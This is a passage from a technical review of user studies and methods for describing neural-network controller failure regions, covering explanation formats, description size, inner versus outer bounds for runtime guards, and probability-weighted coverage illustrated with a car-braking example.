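Four of the eight ASQ-IT users named both conditions exactly, compared with one of the five video watchers. Most of the others gave a partly correct answer. The sample is too small to show a reliable difference, but the interviews help explain the result. Four of the five video watchers had the right trigger among their early guesses, but three later rejected it for a broader answer. They complained that they couldn't request the clips that would refute a guess. ASQ-IT users could search for cars that were above another car but not in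 lane 2, and see whether the fault still occurred.

This task was in one respect easier than finding a real fault, because the trigger had only two conditions and both were in the menus. The failure region of a trained network may have no such exact description.

In a study at Bosch, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, 2023) asked 13 practising engineers to rate the raw counterexamples from a verification tool, then a version that highlighted the faulty components and variable values. Most said the highlighted version helped them understand better and faster. The study had no control group, though, and the ratings measure opinions rather than performance. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people also preferred one format but did not do significantly better with it. The Bosch examples concerned inconsistent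 specifications of car systems, not neural controllers.

### Trees, tables and lists

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes an experiment comparing decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several variables. People answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with tables. Oblique conditions resemble the slanting sides of a polytope, so this result gives some support to describing failures with one variable per condition, though it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

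Later work disagrees on the best format. *RuleMatrix* (2018) notes that other studies contradict the result for tables. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports that trees worked better than a hierarchical table for simulating investment strategies, but structured if-then text worked better than both trees and tables for identifying specific conditions. An engineer may therefore need one layout to classify a state and another to find every rule that mentions speed.

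Rules may also be harder to use when they must be read in order. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a short survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who used models from five methods to make predictions. Accuracy was lowest for the only method that linked its rules with "else if". The paper suggests that the ordering made the model harder to understand, since a reader can't apply the third rule without ruling out the first two. This is weak evidence, because each student made only two predictions per model, but it favours descriptions such as RF-ProVe's list of boxes, where each box is correct or incorrect regardless of the others.

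### How much the number of pieces matters

Longer descriptions are harder to use in some experiments but not in others. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) calls the evidence "limited and conflicting". In one study it reviews, people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently as models grew. Piltaver and colleagues also found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people understood them. In a study of 100 students, however, larger models didn't reduce understanding and may have improved it, because they showed more steps and more relevant attributes. In an older study, medical experts rejected learned rules because they found them too short.

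The size of a temporal logic formula may still matter. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect, but they saw a slight trend towards more errors with larger formulas and suggest that stronger influences may have hidden the effect. Hurley and colleagues also found no significant effect with formulas of 43 to 97 symbols, but many of their participants struggled with the task at every size.

A count is still useful when the difference is large. We don't need an experiment to show that 136 boxes are easier to read than 1,002 polytopes in eight variables. A count is much less informative for comparing a tree of seven nodes with one of ten, especially if the smaller tree uses less familiar variables. It also doesn't reflect mistakes, such as those in FixIt's short preconditions for ordinary programs.

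### What changes for a safety engineer

Siu and colleagues decline to apply their results directly to real robots. Their participants were new to the task, didn't know how often specifications in this game were valid, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. A safety engineer may know the system well, have weeks to study a description, and face serious consequences for approving a bad one. The engineer can also use software to search for exceptions instead of imagining them.

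Experienced readers can still make mistakes. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in formal specification fell back on informal reasoning when a formula referred to things in the real world. Familiar names such as "speed" and "gap" make a predicate easier to read, but they may also lead engineers to assume a cause that isn't in the predicate.

No participants in these experiments used boxes or polytopes that described a neural controller's failures. The experiments also didn't measure whether readers noticed that a description left some failures out. A more relevant experiment would give one group of engineers a description and another a plain list of failing states. Both groups would predict whether the controller would fail from new states and then repair it, and researchers would count the failures that remained.

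### Which approximation suits which use

People need explanations for different tasks. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) mentions developers who debug a system, users who decide how far to trust it, and regulators who assess liability after an accident. The task determines which kind of error in a description of a failure region matters most.

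A runtime guard needs an outer bound because it must not miss a failure. In the braking example, suppose the guard can cut the speed by up to 8 metres per second each second, and the car is at d = 18 and v = 11. This state is outside the exact one-second failure region, so a guard that uses that region does not intervene. The network then speeds the car up to 14 and leaves it 4 metres from the wall. The guard now intervenes, but even its strongest braking leaves a speed of 6, so the car crashes. A guard that uses the outer bound "speed above 10" intervenes at the start, although the state is a false alarm for the first second. It cuts the speed to 3, which leaves a gap of 15 metres and prevents the crash.

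If the outer bound is too loose, a guard may intervene so often that the system can't do its job. Readability matters less here than in other uses because a computer can check thousands of boxes while the system runs, but engineers still have to decide whether to trust them.

An inner bound is more useful to a developer looking for the cause of a fault, because every state in it is a real failure. An outer bound can waste a lot of the developer's time if most of its states are safe, as with the ACAS Xu inputs outside ε-ProVe's safe boxes.

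An inner bound can't show that a repair is complete, because it may have missed some failures. After retraining, the developer needs an outer bound for the new network. If that bound is empty, the property holds everywhere in the permitted range.

### Why volume can mislead about risk

A risk estimate needs the probability that the system enters each part of the failure region. Let P(A) be the probability that a state met in operation lies in the set A. For a failure region F and a description B, the weighted coverage is

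P(F ∩ B) / P(F).

This has the same form as coverage by volume, but states count in proportion to how often they occur.

Suppose drivers hand control to the braking network 100,000 times, and 200 of those handovers happen in states from which the car hits the wall within a second. The first two boxes below contain only failing states:

| Part of the failure region | Share of its volume | Failing handovers | Share of failures |
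|---|---|---|---|
| Speed from 10 to 11, gap below 12 | 14% | 190 | 95% |
| Speed above 11, gap below 14 | 67% | 10 | 5% |
| Everything else | 19% | 0 | 0% |

An engineer who ranked the boxes by volume would start with the second one, where repairing the controller would prevent 10 crashes. Repairing it in the much smaller first box would prevent 190.

Purity changes in the same way. The description "speed above 10" has a purity of 84 per cent by volume, but drivers going that fast may usually hand over control when the wall is still far away. If only 200 of the 10,000 handovers that match the description lead to a crash within the next second, its purity in operation is 2 per cent.

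Rieder and colleagues plan to focus their explanations on states the trained controller visits often. This should make the explanations shorter and more relevant to normal operation, but the states it visits often may change when engineers retrain the controller or use it somewhere new.

It is also hard to estimate how often rare states occur. In the table, no handover occurred in the last part of the failure region. With 100,000 independent handovers, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A fleet with 10 million handovers a year could still have up to about 300 crashes from states that never appeared in the data.

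An engineer can decide which failures to fix first by how often recorded runs enter each region, but shouldn't delete a region from the description just because no recorded run entered it. Bak and Tran's random simulations of ACAS Xu, for example, missed the high-speed collision that their systematic search found, so weights based on those simulations would have been zero for that collision.
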